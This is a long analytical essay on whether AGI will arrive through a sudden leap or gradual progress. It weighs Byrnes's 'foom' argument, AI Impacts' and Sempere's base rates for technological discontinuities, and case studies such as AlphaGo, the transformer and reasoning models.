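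A larger difficulty for Bostrom's side is the assumption that the components of intelligence multiply. If they do, one weak component ruins the whole, but if they average, strong components make up for it and adding the missing piece raises the total only from 73% to 90%. The workarounds for continual learning all bring systems closer to the average model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has argued that companies can keep scaling their systems and get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Today's AI systems have almost no continual learning in the strict sense, yet they write much of the world's software. If the product model held for every task, they would be close to useless. It may be nearer the truth for a job that lasts a year and has to be learned along the way, where notes and documents are a poor substitute for experience.

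Another assumption in the argument is that only one piece is missing. If two components stand at 0.05, repairing one lifts the whole from 0.2% to 3%, which few people would notice much. Repairing the other then lifts it to 59%. A long list of missing pieces is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait, but not a gradual arrival, because most of the visible change comes with the last repair. Someone who tracked each component separately could anticipate that repair, as long as the list was complete.

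### Recombination as search

The missing piece may be a combination of methods that researchers already have. "Recombinant Growth" (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, models how people get new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. In this model, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas and eventually exceeds anyone's capacity to test them. The work of turning promising combinations into something usable is then what limits growth.

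A hundred methods can be combined into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. One more method adds 100 pairs and 4,950 triples. Most of these combinations are worthless, and nobody has tried most of them.

A search like this can leave a misleading record. Suppose that one triple in 10,000 is very valuable, so that about sixteen exist, and that the field tests 2,000 triples a year at random. (These assumptions are invented.) The field would find a valuable triple every five years on average, with a 37% chance of finding none in any given five years. Five years without a find is therefore weak evidence about the sixth. If something raised the rate of testing tenfold, the field would at first find two a year on average.

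The large numbers count the combinations people haven't tried, but don't measure how many of them would be valuable. There may be sixteen valuable triples or none, and a valuable one may usefully reduce costs without producing anything close to a leap.

Researchers also start with the combinations that theory and experience favour, and in AI thousands of well-paid people are looking through much the same list. If the value of each combination stayed fixed, they should find the best ones early and the poorer ones later, which would make progress fairly smooth. But the value of a combination changes as its ingredients improve. Two methods that each stand at 0.3 give a product of 0.09, and a researcher who tested them together would sensibly drop the idea. Once both have reached 0.8, the product is 0.64, but nobody will find that out without repeating an experiment that failed. Many researchers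 may also confine their search to a small part of the list if everyone believes that one approach is winning.

AI might speed up the search, depending on how much time and computing each test needs. If each test took a researcher one week, testing all 161,700 triples would take about 3,100 years of work. AI that did the work ten times as fast would cut this to 310 years, or less than four months for a thousand researchers. But if each test also needed $10,000 of computing, the computing would cost $1.6 billion no matter how fast the work went. AI that was better at guessing which triples to skip would save both time and money. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in November that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

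Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can easily check a finished proof. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things "that people had toyed with" without having had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. That is close to pure recombination. Keating's first impression of the later proof by Alpöge and Claude was that it was completely different. Terence Tao had said in March that the full hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Only the second would clearly count as combining what was known.

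Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that AI is good at prediction within existing frameworks but is not set up to replace them. Its example is James Clerk Maxwell, who reduced separate laws of electricity and magnetism to a few equations that turned out to imply radio waves. The essay argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted every one of them correctly and never found radio. If AGI needs a new concept, a faster search through old methods may miss it. Yet Maxwell started from laws that other people had found and added one term of his own, so his work doesn't support a firm line between combining ideas and inventing them.

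### From obscurity to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, makes the boldest argument for a leap while agreeing with nearly everything the sceptics say about language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, but he expects somebody to find a different kind of algorithm that can. He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack, and that AI companies make up for its absence with vast amounts of computing and engineering.

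The evidence for the core is the human brain. Its learning algorithm has to be simple enough for a rather small genome to specify, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the brain that evolved on the savannah invented farming, computers and rockets with no change of design. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes expects the new AI to learn the same way.

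The jump would be sudden because a brainlike learner would have to start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get a program like that to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get it far beyond. Language models became useful earlier in their development because they imitate human writing. Until a brainlike learner could do something that they couldn't, it would attract little money or attention. By that point, Byrnes guesses, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The upper end is equivalent to fifteen people working for two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

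Byrnes expects the passage to take at most two years, and possibly less than a week. Training the new AI might take only a gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low from the moment the approach did anything impressive, so even an ordinary amount of effort would produce a sharp takeoff. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI that then does the same, might shorten the passage further, but a sharp takeoff wouldn't require it.

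If Byrnes is right, we can't use language models' scores to judge whether a leap is near, whether they stay flat or climb steadily, because they measure the wrong technology. His view challenges the premise that progress would visibly speed up before a leap, but it doesn't imply that a leap is near. Byrnes puts AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away and doesn't claim to know.

Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are enormous, but names some inventions that could have come years earlier, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which has remained unsolved despite carrying a million-dollar prize for decades, and suggests that a hard problem may have a simple answer that is difficult to find.

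That comparison now looks awkward. The first confirmed proof is 17 million lines long, and a rival one that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI is a 900-page draft. Shorter proofs may follow, so the length is weak evidence. It matters more that a language model helped find the answer. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids in the same class as Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and human researchers to find the new paradigm. Helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond what he expected. He had already replied that he doesn't much care who finds the new paradigm, because he worries about the world after it. But who finds it greatly affects how much warning people get. If very capable language models come first and find it, people will already have had years of increasingly powerful AI to alert them.

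One reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong thought it incoherent to argue for something simpler than a language model by pointing at the brain, which is messier. Another noted that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and took this to mean that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. A third answered that the whole approach might be the bottleneck, which would support Byrnes's argument. Another doubt was about size. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a top gaming card. This is a strong objection to running an artificial learner on such a card only if the learner needs as many connections as the brain, and Byrnes's estimate rests on his views about what the brain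 is computing.

Byrnes argues against gradualists in general that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove. The bottleneck would have to let the new AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. This is the least convincing part of his argument. Engineers usually discover what limits a machine after they build it, and nobody has built this one. If an expert's failure to see a route to an invention is poor evidence that the invention is far away, then Byrnes's failure to see a bottleneck is poor evidence that there is none. One LessWrong reader hoped that such systems would learn badly before they learned well, and so frighten people in time. Byrnes gives reasons to doubt this, but his figure of 30 person-years is still a guess about a method that does not exist.

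### How long a new paradigm might take

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, responds to sceptics who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. It accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, and considers how new it would have to be. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks that AGI may come from another kind of deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. So the missing discovery might be about as large as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010.

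The essay estimates the wait for the next large discovery with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last discovery of a given size, the chance of another within x years is x/(t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a discovery as large as deep learning, the chance is 50% within sixteen years and 25% within a little over five. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized discovery is more than 27 years away.

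That is a good answer to anyone who thinks "new paradigm" means "not in my lifetime", but it is a shakier estimate of when AGI will arrive. It gives the chance of a discovery as important as the transformer, which might not supply what AGI lacks. If only one in three such discoveries did, a 25% chance would shrink to about 8%. The estimate also depends on the choice of landmarks. The essay's list includes language models learning to reason step by step in 2024, and a forecaster who counted that as a paradigm would expect the next one very soon.

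The falling cost of computation is another reason to think the wait could be short. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, one reader estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Small groups could then afford to try many unusual designs at that scale. The reader did not think this alone put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

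A new paradigm would also need time to mature, though perhaps less than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI companies spent most of those years scaling up, and that the data centres they need now exist. The essay predicts that companies will ignore new paradigms as long as enlarging language models keeps working. If scaling stalls, it expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, after which progress will resume where it left off and at about the same rate. On this account AGI may well be near, but it would not arrive abruptly.

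The forecast of smooth progress is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If companies leave promising designs unused for years, competition has not exhausted the good combinations of methods, and a backlog of them may build up. The large data centres could also lead to a jump. If a company first ran a new design in a full-sized data centre after language models had stalled, it might find that the design was already well ahead, and capability would jump by the size of that lead. There would be no jump if the company had tested the design at every scale along the way, because it would have switched when the design drew level with language models.

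## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

How often other technologies have jumped ahead of trend gives a starting estimate of how likely a jump in AI is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for cases in which a technology suddenly got far ahead of its past trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) collects these cases.

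### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for steep graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a measure with a historical record, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They skipped measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

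At each new data point, the researchers judged whether the earlier points looked more like a straight line or an exponential, and calculated the average rate of progress so far. They divided the new gain by that rate to get years of progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That gain would have taken over 130 years at the old rate but took two, so the jump was worth roughly 130 years. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once has no discontinuity by this measure.

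AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". Many of these came from sparse or erratic data, where a point far from the trend isn't very surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a clear trend. AI Impacts called the jumps that met this standard "robust".

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covered 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years, and fifteen had at least one of a hundred. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental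 missile, and a superconductor that works above 90 kelvin.

The results depend a good deal on how the researchers extrapolated past trends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve predicted later ships poorly, since shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger.

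### The atomic bomb and penicillin

The atomic bomb produced one of the largest jumps in the study. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The bomb of 1945 was rated at about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 requires a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give more than 3,000 years.

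The jump disappears when explosive power is measured per dollar. An early atomic bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $16,800 per ton, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no evidence that atomic bombs were a cheap way to make explosions.

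The jump in explosive power was large mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so almost any working nuclear bomb would have been far ahead of TNT. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's example of a reactor suddenly becoming critical is separate from this jump, and would be just as good an analogy if bombs had improved slowly.

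Penicillin is as famous as the atomic bomb, but AI Impacts found no jump in progress from it. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked at syphilis, one of the diseases the drug treated best. Reported cases in the United States fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest departure from trend, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest departure for deaths equaled five years and came around 1940. Penicillin can't have caused that one, because as late as June 1942 there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten patients.

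Penicillin was also no better than the older treatment at curing patients who finished the course. A year of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of them, while an early figure for penicillin was 85%. But perhaps only a quarter of patients got through the year of toxic injections, while nearly all of them could manage about eight days of penicillin. Out of a hundred people who began treatment, the old drugs might have cured 23 and penicillin 85. A graph of patients cured per hundred treated might well show a jump, but AI Impacts did not find enough data to draw it. It also noted that the arsenic drugs had been a huge advance in 1910, when the usual treatment was mercury, so even a fourfold gain might not have stood out from the recent trend.

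### A second count

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% can't be the rate for technologies in general. AI Impacts itself treats the figure as an upper bound. In October 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read a little about each and judged whether it had ever made one. Twelve had probably made a big jump, including aviation, printing, radar and aluminium. Nine had possibly made a medium jump and eleven a small one. The other eighteen, including photography, hearing aids and the roller coaster, probably hadn't made any.

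The survey's judgments are quick impressions. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020), the database behind the survey, justifies its entry for aviation by calling the Wright brothers "more analytical and capable than any before them", rather than by citing a measurement. Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of the big jumps as large and robust, or four technologies in fifty.

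A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had already studied eight of the fifty technologies, which allows a small check on that guess. Sempere had graded seven of the eight as big, and the data confirmed jumps in three. If the same share of Sempere's twelve were confirmed, about five of the fifty technologies would have jumped, which is close to the original guess, though seven cases are very few to go on.

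| | AI Impacts | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 38 trends, picked as likely to contain jumps | 50 technologies from a general list |
| Any jump | 53% | 38%, or 64% counting the "maybes" |
| Large, robust jump | 32% | about 8% |
| Large, robust jump in a given year | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |

The gap between 32% and 8% is what one would expect if AI Impacts' way of choosing cases inflated its figure. The match in the last row is partly luck, because it depends on Sempere's choices to leave out printing and count years from no earlier than 1750. The technologies that did jump then took an average of 88 years to do so, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Since only roughly one technology in ten makes a large jump at all, the chance for any given technology is about 0.1% a year. Including printing and counting from the first mention of each technology would raise the average wait to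 1,055 years.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30%, and the yearly chance to 2% if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. Together, these give a 5% to 6% chance of such a jump within ten years. Sempere said the adjustment was not principled. Sempere made it partly because the language model GPT-3, then new, might have been a jump. Several readers disputed this because GPT-3 seemed to follow the existing trend.

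### Is AI an exception?

AI Impacts sees no convincing reason to put the chance of a sudden leap in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It considers the question open, though, because many people who have thought about it disagree.

AI Impacts replied that most of the arguments for a jump would also apply to many other technologies, which rarely jump. For example, once somebody has built one AGI, copying it onto a million computers is easy. The same is true of an audio player, but each copy of a new audio player replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying could therefore enlarge a jump that had some other cause, but could hardly cause one. Another argument is that intelligence has a simple core, an idea Byrnes later defended, but people have invented plenty of simple things without causing jumps. AI Impacts also doubted that AI's ability to improve AI would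 make much difference, since feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. It conceded that a fast enough loop would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it, even if each step were only a little quicker than the last.

The phrase "extremely low" may be too strong. AI Impacts first published this conclusion in February 2018, when it had verified only about five jumps. After the full count in 2020, Grace wrote that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common.

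The right base rate also depends on what is being predicted. If a trend climbs from 0 to 100 over a thousand years and jumps once, from 40 to 54, the chance that the jump falls in any given year is 0.1%. But the chance that the trend passed a randomly picked level between 0 and 100 during the jump is 14%. These are roughly the averages that AI Impacts found, with large, robust jumps supplying about 14% of all progress. A prediction of whether AI will jump in 2027 should start from the yearly figure. AGI, however, is a level of ability, so a prediction of whether it will arrive in a jump should start from the share of progress. The 14% is too high, because the trends were picked for their jumps. Sempere's 8% is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%, and reducing the 14% to a quarter gives between 3% and 4%, which is still about thirty-five times the yearly figure.

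### Humans and other apes

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the gap between humans and chimpanzees as the standard evidence that AI will be an exception and advance discontinuously. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans acquired language, science and control of most of the planet in a short time by evolutionary standards. AI developers might reach a similar turning point, and they work much faster than evolution does.

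A variant of the argument is that if a brain three or four times larger made that much difference, an AI company might get a similar leap from three or four times as much computing. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped so much, companies would already be using as much as they could get, and would have made the gains gradually as they added more.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a passage in which Christiano explains his reply that evolution did not select for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing tools, doing science or passing on culture, so a simple change that would greatly improve those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Similarly, a breeder who had selected dogs only for their coats for a thousand generations might find that a few generations of selecting for speed made them much faster. That wouldn't show that speed always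 improves in leaps. AI Impacts adds that if progress is measured by short-term survival and reproduction, which is what evolution selects for, it is quite unclear whether humans were much further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of simpler animals.

If that is right, a process that selected for science and technology all along would have first produced some mediocre scientists with chimpanzee-sized brains. A contributor to the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that simple changes must have been available, since humans did evolve, and says the question is whether human developers would miss similar ones. Christiano expects they wouldn't, because they select for usefulness. But developers can select only for what they measure. If the ability that matters most doesn't improve benchmark scores or sales until it is nearly complete,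 they could overlook it much as evolution did.

It is also unclear how much of the human leap took place in the brain. People with brains like ours made stone tools for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success more to being clever as a group, through inventions such as language, than to being vastly cleverer as individuals. Humans can pass on what they learn, whereas most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies. On this account, the major change was that knowledge began to accumulate, very slowly at first. AI systems have had access to humanity's accumulated writing from the start, so they may not undergo an equivalent change.

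A later form of the argument holds that evolution produced the human mind, which learns much faster than evolution and overtook it, and that AI training might likewise produce something inside the AI that learns far faster than the training itself. Some AI safety researchers call such a transition a "sharp left turn". Pope rejects the inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution may deserve a little more weight than Pope gives it, because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. But it is a single case, and its "sudden" change took hundreds of thousands of years, so it is a poor guide to whether AI will change in months. It justifies raising the base rate somewhat, but there is no good way to say by how much.

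### How far a base rate can go

Measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, jumped much more often than other measures. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the sixteen trends of this kind and 0.7 in the others. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. If so, the overall usefulness of AI should rise fairly smoothly while particular abilities jump. This is only partly reassuring, because a jump in one ability can matter more than a smooth trend elsewhere. In 1945, the cost of a ton of explosive force followed a smooth trend, but it mattered much less than the new ability to destroy a city with one aeroplane.

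Some jumps came from steady progress that had no effect on a record until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they didn't change the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the 1,600 miles across. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as any liner. People could have foreseen this jump from a graph of aeroplanes' speed and range, but not from a graph of Atlantic crossings. Grace thinks that people watching rockets could similarly have foreseen the jump from bombers to intercontinental missiles. An AI that isn't yet reliable enough to do a whole job may be like an aeroplane that can't yet cross the ocean, in which case it is better to track its reliability than the number of jobs it has taken over.

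One reader of Sempere's survey thought the exercise nearly useless because, with enough hindsight, almost anything looks continuous on some graph. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years without grasping what it meant. The reader suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and wondered whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the perspective of the Aztecs. This criticism is too harsh, since the few people who see a trend may be able to warn the rest. But it is a fair objection to treating the absence of a jump in the data as proof that there would be time to react.

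A low rate of jumps also doesn't mean that progress will be slow. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 miles an hour each year afterward, about ninety times as fast. Yet no car was even ten years ahead of the straight line through all the records. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace like this. In fourteen of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump may often be the start of a faster trend. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

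AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so its scale is also very coarse for a field already moving fast. In 2020, another reader of Sempere's survey imagined a secret American project, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, that would spend about $1 trillion on an AI system when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending was growing so quickly that this ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it as a substantial discontinuity.

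## Cases in which AI combined existing methods

Ships, bombs and bridges are only a rough guide to AI, which has its own history. Four of its best-known advances combined existing methods: the Go program AlphaGo, the transformer, reasoning models, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. For each, it helps to know how old the parts were, what combining them added, how much the result changed a measure people already tracked, and whether anyone had predicted it.

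### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by trying every move. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

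None of the main methods was new. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. It plays many quick games, called rollouts, from the current position to the end, and runs more of them for moves that have led to wins. Researchers had been training neural networks to predict experts' Go moves since at least 2008. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play, had produced a master-level backgammon program by 1994.

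*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind combined these methods. DeepMind trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move. It was right 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier network. A copy of the policy network then improved by playing against older versions of itself. DeepMind also trained a value network on 30 million positions from self-play to estimate who would win. During a match, the program used the policy network to guide which moves it searched, and judged each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout.

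DeepMind also removed parts of AlphaGo and measured how well it still played. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games. Every version used tree search except the one with only a policy network.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with rollouts only | 1457 |
| AlphaGo with policy network only | 1517 |
| AlphaGo with value network only | 1655 |
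| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program tested | 1929 |
| AlphaGo with value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| AlphaGo with policy and value networks | 2177 |
| AlphaGo with policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| AlphaGo with all three | 2890 |
| AlphaGo with all three, on many machines | 3140 |

With any one of its three parts alone, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, but with any two it was stronger. With all three it was 961 points ahead, and it lost only one of 495 games against other programs. Even without the value network, the policy network and rollouts put AlphaGo 487 points ahead, so the gain didn't depend on one final part. Rivals were also already trying something similar. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, describes a Facebook program that had gained two or three ranks within a few months by using neural networks. An experimental version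 of Zen, another leading program, had also improved after its author reportedly added them. So weaker versions of the combination did appear in public first, as gradualists would expect, but only months before AlphaGo's victory.

The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on the starting point. Go players measure strength in stones, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best programs gained a little under a stone a year in challenge matches during the 1990s, and that Zen had gained nearly a rank a year since 2009. AlphaGo was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone, which looks like four years of progress in one step. In the 2021 debate among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano instead compared AlphaGo with the programs of 2012. It was four or five stones stronger than they were, nearly four years later, so it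 was roughly on the old trend. Progress had slowed in between, and AlphaGo made up for the slowdown. AI Impacts' method subtracts elapsed time, so from that starting point it would count AlphaGo as a small jump or none.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was a larger jump. It learned entirely from games against itself and was about 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is sixteen years of progress in five. After allowing for faster hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, Christiano put it roughly ten years ahead of trend, the smallest jump that AI Impacts would have recorded. His graph of progress in stones was from before AlphaGo existed, although Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked that measure in hindsight because it made progress look smooth.

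Hardware and effort explain some of the gain. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo on a single graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and DeepMind's largest version used 280. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, while individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs. But according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs had no good way to use them until tree search arrived.

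Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a program's victory over a Go professional was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was one of them. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength to predict a superhuman program in four years, and was off by about a year. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. Extrapolating the trend worked better here than judging how hard the problem seemed. However, nobody has counted the extrapolations that failed, and one made in early 2015 would have projected the recent slowdown forward.

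Even the later records can't show exactly how sudden the change was. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. Ratings jumped sharply on the full-sized board with deep learning in 2016, but hardly rose on a small one. However, the server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph has no data for the years when a gradual rise would have been visible.

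### The transformer and large language models

Attention, the central idea of the transformer, is about three years older than the transformer itself. It lets a network working on one word draw on whichever other words matter most to it. Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues introduced it in 2014 for machine translation, where earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Their network was still recurrent, meaning that it read words one after another, so training was slow because each step had to wait for the last.

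In 2017 "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept the attention mechanism of earlier models without their recurrence. The design also used skip connections, a 2015 technique that lets signals bypass layers and makes deep networks easier to train. The paper added refinements, such as running several attention mechanisms side by side. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips very well.

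On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer beat the best earlier systems by about two points, roughly a year's progress at the rate scores had been rising. More importantly, it let companies put far more computing to good use. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million weights in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. A forecaster who followed translation scores in 2017 would have had little reason to expect GPT-3. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, described plans to extend the design to images, audio and video, which others later did, but it predicted nothing like a general-purpose chatbot.

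Researchers still argue over whether the transformer was one step or many. Those who call it one step say that it took a different design, which nobody would have reached by slowly adjusting a simple network. On this view, AGI may also come from a different design, developed in a line of research that few people now favour.

The other side points to the intermediate designs. Long short-term memory, a recurrent network that remembers over longer stretches, came in 1997. Attention followed in 2014, then networks that apply attention within a single text, and then the transformer, which developers have kept revising. Within months of the transformer paper, researchers showed that recurrent language models also improved predictably with more data. A graph of the best models' prediction errors has no obvious break in 2017, the year of that paper, only a possible change of slope. Many small improvements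 can also add up to a large one. Volunteers competing to train a small language model made training 15 times faster with 21 separate changes, each of which increased speed by about 14% on average.

These arguments are partly about different things. A design can change abruptly while performance improves smoothly, because people usually adopt a new design when it is only slightly better than the old one. Performance matters more to anyone hoping for warning, and the evidence on performance favours progress in many steps. But it is unclear which measure of performance to use. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked whether any metric of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would capture the change in kind that many people felt. Christiano answered that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3, so a large improvement was no surprise. That is a good reply to the claim that the method changed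 suddenly, but it is less reassuring to people who had to deal with the results, since a company can raise its spending a hundredfold in a year without publishing anything beforehand.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, combine language models with reinforcement learning. By 2024, language models were several years old and reinforcement learning was decades old. Google researchers had shown in early 2022 that large language models solve more arithmetic problems if they write down the intermediate steps. The same year, another group trained a model on its own written solutions, using only those that had reached the right answer. OpenAI developed the idea on a much larger scale. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. With enough of this training,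 models learned to write for much longer, notice mistakes and try another approach.

Reasoning models scored far higher than earlier models on existing tests. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1, its first reasoning model, averaged 74%. The most famous example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then at Google, created in 2019. The solver sees a few grids of coloured squares and has to work out the rule that transforms them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

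At their earlier pace of five points every four years, language models would have needed more than fifty years to go from 5% to 75.7%, but this comparison overstates the jump because the pace is based on only two scores, both near zero. A preview version of o1 had also reached roughly 20% in September, three months before the o3 result, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Programs built specially for the puzzles had done much better than chatbots, with a record of 33% in 2023 and about 55% by late 2024 on a similar hidden set. Someone following the best score by any method would therefore have seen fast progress rather than a sudden leap. Chollet had long argued that larger language models alone would not be enough and that deep learning had to be combined with some kind of search. He was broadly right that something new was needed, but the o3 result still surprised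 him.

Chollet's tests have since become harder, and the best models have caught up each time. ARC Prize's *Results* gives official scores for all three versions, including these from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
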